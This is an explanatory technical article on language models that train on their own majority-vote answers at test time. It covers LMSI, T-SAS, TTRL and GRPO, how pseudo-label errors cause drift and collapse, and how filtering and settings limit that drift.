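# Language models that train on their own answers at test time: how the loop works, why it drifts and how drift is limited

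## What it means to train on one's own answers at test time

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training means changing the weights. An optimiser calculates how a small change in each weight would affect some score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that score. Inference means running the model with its current weights to get an answer. Usually a model is trained first, and its weights stay fixed once it is in service.

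In test-time training, the weights keep changing while the model is in use, and the model trains on the questions people ask it. Those questions come without answers, so the training signal has to come from somewhere else, and the easiest source is the model itself. The usual method is to sample several answers to a question, take the most common one and train the model as though it were correct. *OptPO* (2025), a paper on reducing the computation used for sampling, divides this procedure into estimating a label by vote and then updating the weights towards it. The update can be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen responses token by token, or reinforcement learning, in which each response receives a numerical reward and training makes high-reward responses more likely.

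The usual explanation for how a model can learn from its own answers is that correct solutions agree with one another while mistakes differ, so the most common of many answers is right more often than a single answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the most common answer on a single try. On some questions that answer is wrong, and training reinforces the error.

### One question, eight answers

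Suppose a model is asked "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" It answers 24 with probability 35%, answers 18 with probability 25%, and spreads the remaining 40% over many other numbers. The correct answer, or ground truth, is 24, but researchers use it only to evaluate the result, not in the loop. In reinforcement learning, a model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a question is called a *policy*. It is usually written π(y | x), the probability of response y to question x. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, including its reasoning and final answer.

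Eight rollouts end in 24, 18, 20, 24, 12, 18, 24 and 16. The *majority vote* is 24, with a *vote share* of 3/8. ("Majority" in this literature means the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half of the votes.) So 24 becomes the *pseudo-label*, an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct. In the reinforcement learning version, the three rollouts that end in 24 receive a reward of 1 and the other five receive 0.

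Another eight rollouts from the same policy could easily have come out differently:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, sorted | 24, 24, 24, 18, 18, 20, 16, 12 | 18, 18, 18, 24, 24, 20, 16, 12 |
| Pseudo-label | 24 | 18 |
| Vote share | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Pseudo-label equals ground truth | yes | no |
| Rollouts with the reward they deserve | 8/8 | 3/8 |
| Correct rollouts | 3/8 | 2/8 |

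In the second batch, the three 18s get a reward they shouldn't, the two 24s don't get one they should, and the last three answers correctly get 0. The vote share is the same in both batches, so it does not show which label is correct.

The second batch was bad luck, since the model does favour 24. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from a worse one. They define the *population majority* as the answer with the highest probability under the policy, which would win if sampling went on without limit. A finite sample can miss it: with the probabilities above, 18 gets more votes than 24 in about 27% of batches of eight and about 13% of batches of 64. More sampling therefore helps, but only when the population majority is right. If the model had favoured 18 from the start, a larger sample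 would have made it more likely to choose the wrong label, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody can in general detect this case without outside information.

Now the update. Many methods include a *KL penalty*, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy, often the model as it was before training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximises

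expected reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger τ holds the policy closer to the reference. If training ran until this quantity could rise no further, each rewarded response would gain probability by a factor of e^(1/τ) relative to the unrewarded ones. With τ = 1 and the first batch's label, the probability of 24 would go from 35% to 59%; with τ = 2, to 47%. With the second batch's label and τ = 1, the probability of 18 would rise from 25% to 48% and that of 24 would fall to 24%. One unlucky vote would then have turned the wrong answer into the population majority, and later votes would tend to confirm it. Real updates are much smaller steps than this, and they act on weights that all questions share, so a change made for one question also affects the answers to others.

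### Words for what the loop does and how well it does it

The reward in this example is an *intrinsic reward*, a training signal computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. An external reward depends on something outside the model, such as the result of running a piece of code. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides intrinsic rewards into two families. Ensemble-based rewards measure agreement among several rollouts, as the vote does. Certainty-based rewards need only one rollout and measure how concentrated the model's token probabilities are along it. The paper argues that all intrinsic methods tend to cause *sharpening*, which concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred. *Collapse* is the end state of sharpening, in which nearly all probability sits on one answer, right or wrong, or on one degenerate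 pattern.

Some of the measurements need the ground truth, but vote share and the *flip rate* do not. The flip rate is how often a question's majority answer changes from one training step to the next. If the pseudo-labels for the divisor question over five steps were 24, 18, 24, 24 and 24, the label would have changed at two of the four transitions, giving a flip rate of 0.5.

*Label accuracy* is the fraction of questions whose pseudo-label is correct, and *reward accuracy* is the fraction of rollouts that get the reward the ground truth would have given them. Both require the ground truth. The two can differ widely. In the second batch in the table, the label is wrong, but three of the eight rewards are right. Three more measures describe the model's ability. *Pass@1* is the accuracy of a single sample, which is 35% for the divisor question. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k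 samples is correct, which is 1 − 0.65⁸, or about 97%, for k = 8. *Maj@n* is the accuracy of the majority vote over n samples. The gap between 35% and 97% is typical of questions that a model can solve but does not solve reliably, and the vote matters most on these questions.

Papers use different names for these measures, so a reader has to check the definitions before comparing figures across papers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the vote share "majority ratio". *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calls it "match rate", and uses "label accuracy" for the fraction of a problem's responses that are correct, which is closer to pass@1.

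### Changing the weights, computing more, changing the prompt

A system can use voting without training by sampling eight answers, reporting the most common one and leaving the weights unchanged. The gain applies only to that answer, and the next question needs eight samples again. Researchers usually call this test-time scaling, although Zuo and colleagues use the term more broadly and count test-time training as one branch of it. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, object that scaling alone cannot correct a model's misconceptions. They are right, but a vote used as a training label has the same limit because it comes from the same model. The clearer advantage of changing the weights is that the improvement lasts, although a harmful update lasts too. After a successful update, one sample can do what previously took eight,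 and what the model learned from one question may help with another.

Adding text to the prompt is a third option. Worked examples or notes from earlier attempts can change a model's answers substantially, but only while the text is there. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still count prompts and external memory, along with weights, among the things a system can update at test time, so their "test-time learning" is a wider category than training on pseudo-labels, which changes weights. A system can also combine these options. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) pairs each of five ways of handling the context with each of three ways of handling the weights (frozen, or updated by one of two methods), which gives fourteen forms of adaptation and one baseline with none.

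### A whole test set, a stream, a single question

How much an update matters depends on which questions follow it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) sorts the methods for image classifiers into three settings, and the same division works for language models.

A system may have the whole unlabelled test set before it must answer any questions. It can then go over them many times before giving its final answers. Zuo and colleagues work in this setting, adapting a model to one benchmark at a time and testing it on the same benchmark. They leave streams of questions to future work. Each pass produces new votes from the updated model, so the labels can improve as the model does, but they can also get worse because an early mistake influences the next vote on the same question.

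In a stream, questions arrive one after another or in small batches, and the system sees each only once. The weights carry over from step to step. In the notation of *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), the update at step t starts from θ_{t−1}, the weights produced by the previous step. A bad update therefore affects every later question. The timing of evaluation also matters, because accuracy on a question means something different before and after the model has trained on it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* scores only the first round of attempts at each task, before any update on that task, so the score reflects what the model carried over from earlier tasks.

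When a model adapts to a single question, it starts each time from the original weights, θ₀. In QueST, a method from Song and colleagues, the model writes five problems similar to the question and solves them. A short run of fine-tuning on these problems and solutions (ten steps for most benchmarks, forty for the hardest) adjusts a small set of added weights while the original ones stay frozen. The adjusted model then answers the real question. For Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 42.6%. The pseudo-labels are the model's solutions to the problems it invented, and they aren't chosen by vote, so the method relies on the model solving these easier problems correctly. Because each question starts from the original weights, wrong solutions don't affect later questions, but nothing useful the model learned carries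 over either.

### Origins

The idea is older than language models, and He and colleagues trace it to work on classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2004 Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio used entropy minimisation to learn from examples without labels. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, measures how undecided a prediction is: two classes at 50% each give 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. Lowering it on unlabelled examples pushes the classifier towards confident predictions. The justification was that a good boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples, and a classifier with such a boundary will be confident about most examples. Dong-Hyun Lee's pseudo-label method of 2013 did something similar more directly, by training the classifier on its own most probable class as if that were the true label.

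In 2020 Dequan Wang and colleagues applied entropy minimisation at test time. Their method, Tent, adapts an image classifier to test images that differ from its training images. It updates only the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. Niu and colleagues describe Tent as simple and computationally efficient, but dependent on the assumption that confident predictions are usually correct. When that assumption fails, they write, entropy methods can reinforce confident mistakes or collapse, a weakness shared by the later majority-vote methods.

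Unlike a classifier, which picks from a short list of classes, a language model can reach the same final answer through many different chains of reasoning, so researchers sampled several and counted how often the final answers agreed. In 2022 Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers, a method later known as LMSI. Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Self-Adaptive Small Language Models for Question Answering*, applied the approach to much smaller models and to unlabelled test questions, and Zuo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in 2025. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places TLM in the same line of work, although TLM uses neither voting nor answers and instead trains a model to assign higher probability to the text of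 the test questions.

### Self-editing from graded answers

Test-time training can use labels. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) lists several signals, including the reconstruction of worked examples that come with a task, for which the task supplies the correct answers. Two papers from November 2026 are easier to mistake for label-free learning, because in both a model improves itself without gradient-based training.

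Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights through a Python session. The model could inspect the weights, change them and run itself a limited number of times to compare its answers with and without the edit. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. But the model relied on graded answers to practice problems, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer. The model could also use the grades to decide whether to abandon an edit, and it withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that had a final check on reserved problems.

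*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) relies on reference answers in a similar way. In each of five rounds, a 27-billion-parameter model generated eight candidate edits to its own weights, and the system kept the best one only if it raised accuracy on 500 problems whose answers were hidden from the model. No candidate passed in the fifth round, so the model did not change. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.3% to 77.75%, and pass@4 rose from 82.6% to 84.8%.

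A loop that trains on its own votes has no such gate. It raises the agreement among its own answers, which can go up while accuracy goes down. The two self-editing systems get their information about right and wrong from an answer key, as ordinary supervised training does, although they look less like ordinary training than the voting loop because no optimiser changes their weights.

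## The loop with supervised fine-tuning

The simplest complete version of the loop uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. After the vote, a filter may discard the questions on which the samples disagree. The model then trains on the rest and answers all the questions again. LMSI (2022) and T-SAS (2023) set this pattern. The T-SAS models were tiny by current standards, but later methods still reuse most parts of both systems.

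### LMSI

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported that voting over several chains of reasoning works better than relying on a single one, and proposed fine-tuning on the voted answers as future work. Huang, Gu and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

For each question, the model wrote 32 solutions, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer. The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, was 0.7. The majority answer became the pseudo-label, and every solution that ended in it was added to the training data. In one of the paper's examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20%. Two of three solutions add the tip to the $90 bill and get $108. The third omits the appetizer and gets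 $96, so only the first two become training text. Each selected solution appeared in four formats: with or without worked examples in the prompt, and with either the full reasoning or only the answer as the text to learn.

LMSI dropped no question for low agreement, although the paper describes the selected solutions as "high-confidence". Vote share still determined how many solutions to each question were kept. A question on which all 32 solutions agreed supplied 128 training examples, while one with a winning vote of 8 supplied 32. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Huang and colleagues found that majority answers with a higher vote share were more often correct. Questions with wrong majority answers therefore tended to supply fewer examples.

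Training raised single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost the 74.4% that the original model had reached by voting over 32 samples. The trained model therefore got most of the benefit of voting from a single answer. Voting with the trained model gave 82.1%, and a vote over five of its samples was more accurate than a vote over 32 from the original. Training on answers without the reasoning text raised single-answer accuracy only to 61.6%.

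LMSI trained on unlabelled questions from the benchmarks' training sets and was evaluated on other questions. It was therefore not test-time training in the strict sense, and its gain can't come from fitting the evaluated questions. The model also produced all its labels before any training, so a wrong label could not influence a later vote. One sign of sharpening was that the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model's output distribution had become more concentrated.

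Smaller models gained less. In the conference version of the paper, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Single-answer accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.1% on GSM8K but fell from 35.9% to 35.4% on ANLI-A2, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that the method suits large models better.

### T-SAS

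Jeong and colleagues tried the approach on small models anyway, and trained them on the test questions themselves. Their method, T-SAS (Test-time Self-Adaptive Small LMs), produces varied answers in a different way from LMSI and adds a filter. The task is also simpler in form, since the model reads a Wikipedia passage and gives a short answer with no reasoning.

The main experiments used FLAN-T5, a family of models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, at 250 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions (Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia from the web) and SQuAD (questions that annotators wrote after reading a passage). The *T-SAS* code repository takes the questions from the datasets' public development files, which include the answers, but the training did not use those answers.

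LMSI got its variety from sampling tokens. Top-k sampling, the version that Jeong and colleagues used for comparison, limits each choice to the k most probable next tokens and draws one at random. Monte Carlo dropout instead varies the network itself, which token sampling leaves unchanged. Dropout began as a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero to prevent overfitting, and developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept it on when making predictions. Each pass through the network drops a new random set of units, and dropping a unit amounts to setting a whole column of weights to zero. The average over many passes is the prediction, and the spread shows how uncertain the model is. They wanted a measure of uncertainty because a classifier can put a very high probability on one class even for an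 input unlike anything in its training data.

Gal and Ghahramani derived the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. That interpretation is disputed. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists several objections, including that the procedure's results depend strongly on the dropout setting and agree poorly with true Bayesian results. T-SAS only needs answers to vary more when the model is likely to be wrong, so it doesn't depend on the Bayesian interpretation.

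For a question q with passage d, T-SAS generates 15 answers

aⱼ = LM(d, q; θ ⊙ Mⱼ),  j = 1, …, 15,

where θ stands for the weights, Mⱼ is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The majority answer â becomes the pseudo-label. If its vote share is below 0.7, T-SAS drops the question, so at least 11 of the 15 answers must agree. The model then goes through the remaining questions five times, minimising the cross-entropy loss

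L = −Σₜ log p_θ(âₜ | d, q, â_<t).

The sum runs over the tokens of the pseudo-label, and the loss is small when the model assigns each token a high probability given the tokens before it. The formula does not depend on whether â is correct.

### Ten answers and two thresholds

Suppose a passage says that work on a bridge began in 1931 and that the bridge opened in 1937. The question is when the bridge opened. Of ten sampled answers, six are "1937", three are "1931" and one is "in 1937". If the vote compares exact strings, "in 1937" counts as a different answer, so the vote share of "1937" is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the question, but a threshold of 0.7 discards it even though the label "1937" is right.

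The table lists the bridge question with five others. The "push" column shows how strongly the first training step favours the winning answer. If we treat each answer as a single unit and the winner has probability p, a step on −log p raises the winner's score in proportion to 1 − p. We use the vote share as an estimate of p.

| Question | Votes for winner | Winner correct? | Push | Kept at 0.5 | Kept at 0.7 |
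|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | yes | 0 | yes | yes |
| B | 8 of 10 | yes | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| C (bridge) | 6 of 10 | yes | 0.4 | yes | no |
| D | 5 of 10 | no | 0.5 | yes | no |
| E | 9 of 10 | no | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| F | 3 of 10 | no | 0.7 | no | no |

With no filter, half of the labels are right, and the total push is 0.6 towards right answers and 1.3 towards wrong ones. A threshold of 0.5 keeps five labels, three of them right, and the two pushes are equal at 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 keeps three labels, two of them right, and the push is 0.2 towards right answers and 0.1 towards wrong ones. The stricter filter gives a better ratio but removes most of the training signal. This is known as the trade-off between quantity and quality in work on image classifiers. *SoftMatch* (2023) describes training on every pseudo-label as one extreme, with the most data and the worst labels.

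Question E passes both thresholds, and its share of the training questions grows from a fifth to a third as the filter gets stricter. Any vote-share threshold that keeps B also keeps E. E is probably a case of the wrong population majority that Wang and colleagues describe.

A strict filter mostly keeps questions that the model already answers well, but training on them can still improve its answers to other questions, partly because all questions share the same weights. Jeong and colleagues give two examples. In one, an unfamiliar prompt made the model reply with list markers such as "[ii]" and "(iv)" when asked which Japanese company bought CBS Records. No answer came near the threshold, so T-SAS dropped the question. After training on other questions, the model correctly answered "sony". The other example asked who played Gwen Stacy in *The Amazing Spider-Man*. The answer "howard" received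 six of the 15 votes, ahead of the correct "emma stone" with five. T-SAS dropped this question too, and the adapted model got it right. An LMSI-style baseline without a filter trained on its wrong majority answers in both cases and then made the same kind of error again.

### Results

The main measure was exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. "Greedy" in the table means training on one answer per question, generated by always choosing the most probable token. The majority-vote column shows results for the LMSI recipe with top-k sampling and no filter, and the last column shows results for a model trained on the datasets' labelled training questions.

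| Dataset, model size | Unadapted | Greedy | Soft vote | Majority vote | T-SAS | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 250M | 37.21 | 32.75 | 39.53 | 39.81 | 41.70 | 67.47 |
| Natural Questions, 780M | 53.76 | 56.78 | 54.29 | 56.79 | 63.90 | 73.41 |
| Natural Questions, 3B | 54.53 | 59.34 | 58.17 | 62.87 | 63.96 | 74.36 |
| TriviaQA, 250M | 51.83 | 52.95 | 49.57 | 56.55 | 60.67 | 71.78 |
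| TriviaQA, 780M | 69.77 | 69.05 | 69.02 | 70.47 | 74.46 | 80.84 |
| TriviaQA, 3B | 75.27 | 76.94 | 75.15 | 77.34 | 78.38 | 81.93 |
| SQuAD, 250M | 59.93 | 57.20 | 51.79 | 60.42 | 63.02 | 69.94 |
| SQuAD, 780M | 68.33 | 64.62 | 65.78 | 69.19 | 71.34 | 74.26 |
| SQuAD, 3B | 71.66 | 73.03 | 71.13 | 73.42 | 73.84 | 75.58 |

Training on single greedy answers lowered accuracy in four of the nine cases, including the 250M model on Natural Questions, which fell from 37.21 to 32.75. T-SAS raised accuracy in all nine. Its largest gain was for the 780M model on Natural Questions, which rose from 53.76 to 63.90 and closed about half of the gap to the model trained on labelled data.

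The plain majority vote also helped every time, though, and T-SAS beat it by only 0.4 to 1.1 points with the 3B model. The additions in T-SAS helped the smaller models more, whose votes were presumably less reliable.

Jeong and colleagues also removed one component at a time on Natural Questions. They reported these results in F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference:

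| F1 on Natural Questions | 780M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 65.34 | 66.39 |
| T-SAS without stochastic sampling | 67.67 | 74.10 |
| T-SAS without filtering | 68.25 | 73.24 |
| Full T-SAS | 74.20 | 75.29 |

"Without stochastic sampling" means one answer per question, filtered by the probability that the model gave it. For the 780M model, filtering single answers adds 2.3 points and unfiltered voting adds 2.9, but combining filtering and voting adds 8.9. For the 3B model, either filtering or voting alone gives most of the combined gain.

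Dropout also seems to be useful mainly because of the filter. Without filtering, the 780M model had an F1 of 68.25 when voting over dropout samples and 68.08 when voting over top-k samples. The 3B model did worse with dropout, at 73.24 against 74.17. Jeong and colleagues found that dropout produced more varied wording (0.24 against 0.14 on their measure of lexical diversity). They argue that this variety makes poor labels easier to filter out, because when the model is uncertain, its answers differ from one another and fall below the threshold.

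### Soft and hard pseudo-labels

All the labels so far have been hard, so one answer is the target and every other answer counts as wrong. A soft label keeps the proportion of each answer. For the bridge question, it would be 60% "1937", 30% "1931" and 10% "in 1937", and training would push the model toward all three percentages.

The vote shares used as soft labels are roughly the probabilities the model already has. Training on a soft target q changes each answer's logit in proportion to q − p, where p is the model's current probability for that answer. This difference is zero when the target equals the model's own distribution, so in this idealised case a soft label leaves the model unchanged, while a hard label sharpens its distribution. In practice, the votes come from a few samples of randomly masked networks, so training does change the model, but some of the change is towards wrong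 answers.

In the T-SAS experiments, adapting with soft voting made all three models worse on both TriviaQA and SQuAD. The largest drop was from 59.93 to 51.79, for the 250M model on SQuAD. Jeong and colleagues blame the inaccurate answers that soft voting has to include. But soft voting improved all three models on Natural Questions.

In image classification, by contrast, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) reports better results with soft labels than with hard ones. But its training objective also includes an entropy term that concentrates each soft label on a single class, because the guidance would otherwise be too weak. This restores some of the sharpening that a hard label provides. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) calls hard labels the dominant strategy in that field and cites work favoring each kind of label. The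 T-SAS result, which comes from small models giving short text answers, may therefore not hold elsewhere.

### The passages contained the answers

The main limit of T-SAS is that every question came with a passage known to contain the answer. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to find such a passage first. With the passages, adaptation raised the 3B model's exact match on Natural Questions from 54.53 to 63.96, compared with 12.09 to 12.29 without them. The loop evidently made the model better at finding and phrasing answers contained in a passage, but did not supply missing facts.

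FLAN-T5 had already been trained on many question-answering datasets, which is another reason for caution. Jeong and colleagues therefore tested the 3B model on two datasets it had not seen. Exact match rose from 51.69 to 53.42 on cpgQA, which covers clinical guidelines, and from 64.55 to 67.95 on the English part of TyDiQA. Both gains are much smaller than the one on Natural Questions.

### What later methods kept and replaced

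Moradi, Mudur and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training*, kept the sampling, the threshold and the fine-tuning but replaced the vote with a separate verifier model. In their method, VDS-TTT, the verifier scores up to 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the best one becomes the training target if it scores at least 0.99. On harder competition problems they had to lower the threshold to 0.9 to avoid discarding nearly everything, the same trade-off as in the example above. Their largest reported relative gain over the original model was 32%. Because the verifier brings in outside information, this result is weak evidence of what a model can learn from agreement among its own answers.

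In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) vary the input instead. Their method, TTAdapt, makes 16 altered copies of the same image and prompt and gives them to a model that reads both images and text. For each token of the answer, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the copies and picks the most probable token. This produces a single pseudo-label without a vote over finished answers. TTAdapt then fine-tunes the model on that label and restores the original weights before the next question.

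The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 43.8 to 50.3, but averaging over the copies without any training had already raised it to 48.3. Over 90% of the total gain came from three benchmarks on which the original model had scored 0, 0 and 9.1. The zero scores suggest that the model was giving answers in the wrong form, which the loop can fix without improving the model's knowledge. On three benchmarks where the original model was already fairly good, performance fell by 1 to 3 points. Kaya and colleagues recommend gentler adaptation in such cases.

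Other methods kept the vote but weighted it. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) mentions one that weights votes by the model's confidence and another that weights them by the results of running code. The largest change was replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *AQA-TTRL* (2025), which applies the loop to questions about audio, argues that fine-tuning copies noisy pseudo-labels directly and that learning from rewards tolerates the noise better. But the rewards still come from the same vote, so a wrong majority pushes the model toward the wrong answer with either method.

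## The loop with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the responses that won the vote, while reinforcement learning also makes the losing responses less likely. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), from Zuo and colleagues, is the standard version of the voting loop with rewards, and many later methods change only one part of it.

### One pass

For each question, TTRL works as follows:

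1. The model samples 64 responses.
2. A majority vote over the final answers sets the pseudo-label. The published pseudo-code uses Python's standard counter, which settles a tie in favour of the answer that appeared first.
3. Responses that match the pseudo-label receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0.
4. The optimiser updates the weights on 32 of the 64 responses. Voting over more responses than it trains on saves computation.

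On the next pass, the updated model writes 64 new responses to the same question, and a new vote sets the label. Each TTRL label is used for only one update, unlike the fixed labels in LMSI.

TTRL's stated objective is to maximise the expected reward E[r(y, y\*)], where y is a response and y\* is the pseudo-label. The pseudo-label depends on the same weights that the optimiser is changing, but each update treats it as a constant.

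### GRPO

TTRL's default optimiser is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics. A reward of 1 means more on a question that the model rarely answers correctly than on one it always does. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward, and the result is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to one question, uses their average reward as the baseline and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards:

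Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Every token of response i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. The optimiser then maximises the average, over tokens and responses, of

min( ρ Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ),

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that once a rewarded token has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, raising it further earns nothing until the next round of sampling.

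*DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. TTRL sets this coefficient to zero, so τ in the earlier KL formula is 0 and the optimum puts all probability on the rewarded responses. Only the clip, a small learning rate and a limited number of passes keep TTRL from reaching that optimum.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on f, the fraction of the group that receives a 1. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, derive √((1 − f)/f) for the rewarded responses, and the same algebra gives −√(f/(1 − f)) for the others:

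| Fraction rewarded (f) | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 |

If all the responses agree, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on the weights. This is fairly common on easier questions. *TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting TTRL's rewards, reports 2,557 active groups out of 2,880 in a run on MATH problems, so about 11% provided no training signal.

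The method also works with PPO instead of GRPO. Zuo and colleagues got similar accuracy with both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and training was somewhat more stable with PPO.

### Settings and cost

Zuo and colleagues make 80 passes over AIME 2024 (30 problems from a demanding American school competition), 30 over AMC, an easier competition, and 10 over MATH-500. They argue that small, hard sets need more passes because the model needs more attempts to explore enough. They limit responses to 3,072 tokens, use a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and run the experiments on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each.

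Training for 80 passes over 30 problems, with 64 responses per problem in each pass, requires 153,600 responses. Voting once on each problem without training requires 1,920. The extra computation makes more sense if the adapted model is also used to answer other questions.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Zuo and colleagues show two failed runs on AIME, one with an unsuitable sampling temperature and one with an unsuitable batch size. In both, the model's entropy stayed high instead of falling. They recommend a temperature of 1.0 rather than 0.6 on hard benchmarks so that the model explores more.

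### Results

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for mathematics, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* lists pass@1 before and after TTRL for this model and three others:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
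| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.4 → 7.9 | 24.5 → 40.7 | 53.2 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |

These gains are large for a procedure that is given no correct answers, but they shrink as the problems get harder, and some scores fell. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from 29.1% to 27.7%. Mistral-Nemo, a general-purpose model, dropped from 0.8% to 0 on AIME. If each of the 30 AIME problems gets 16 sampled answers, as is usual in this work, 0.8% is four correct answers out of 480, and a vote is unlikely to select a right answer that appears so rarely.

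Yan and colleagues reran TTRL to compare it with their own method, and the gains on mathematics competitions held up. With 64 votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 34.0% to 68.1% on AMC and from 4.6% to 19.0% on the 2025 AIME. On GPQA, where they measured a lower starting point, it rose from 23.0% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. The clearest failure was on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 10.1% to a peak of 10.8%, then fell significantly during training. With 32 votes, it peaked at 14.5% before falling. Their own method reached over 41% with either number of votes, so the model was capable of much more.

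Zuo and colleagues reported a relative gain of 159% on AIME in the first version of their paper and 211% in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The first version used greedy decoding, with one answer per problem, and accuracy rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 problems to 13. The later version averaged accuracy over several sampled answers per problem, and the average rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Both gains are about 27 percentage points, and the relative gains differ mainly because the starting accuracy was lower in the later version.

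Greedy scores on 30 problems are also coarse, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. In three further runs with preview code, Zuo and colleagues got 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, a difference of one problem. The first version of the paper reported no gain on AIME for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but both models roughly doubled their scores in the later evaluation. The change of measure may not explain all of this discrepancy, because the two versions also used different training settings (the first trained on 16 responses per question and made 60 passes over AIME).

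### Ending above the first vote

Zuo and colleagues found that, after TTRL training, the average accuracy of 64 single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote over 64 answers on every benchmark they compared. Voting with the trained model raised accuracy further. If TTRL had instead voted once, kept the labels and trained until the model reproduced them perfectly, pass@1 would only have matched the original model's maj@n.

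The model can exceed the accuracy of its first vote partly because the labels change during training. If the first vote gets 60 of 100 test questions right, fixed labels would cap the model at 60. With fresh votes, the majority answer to a question can change from wrong to right, and from then on training reinforces the right answer.

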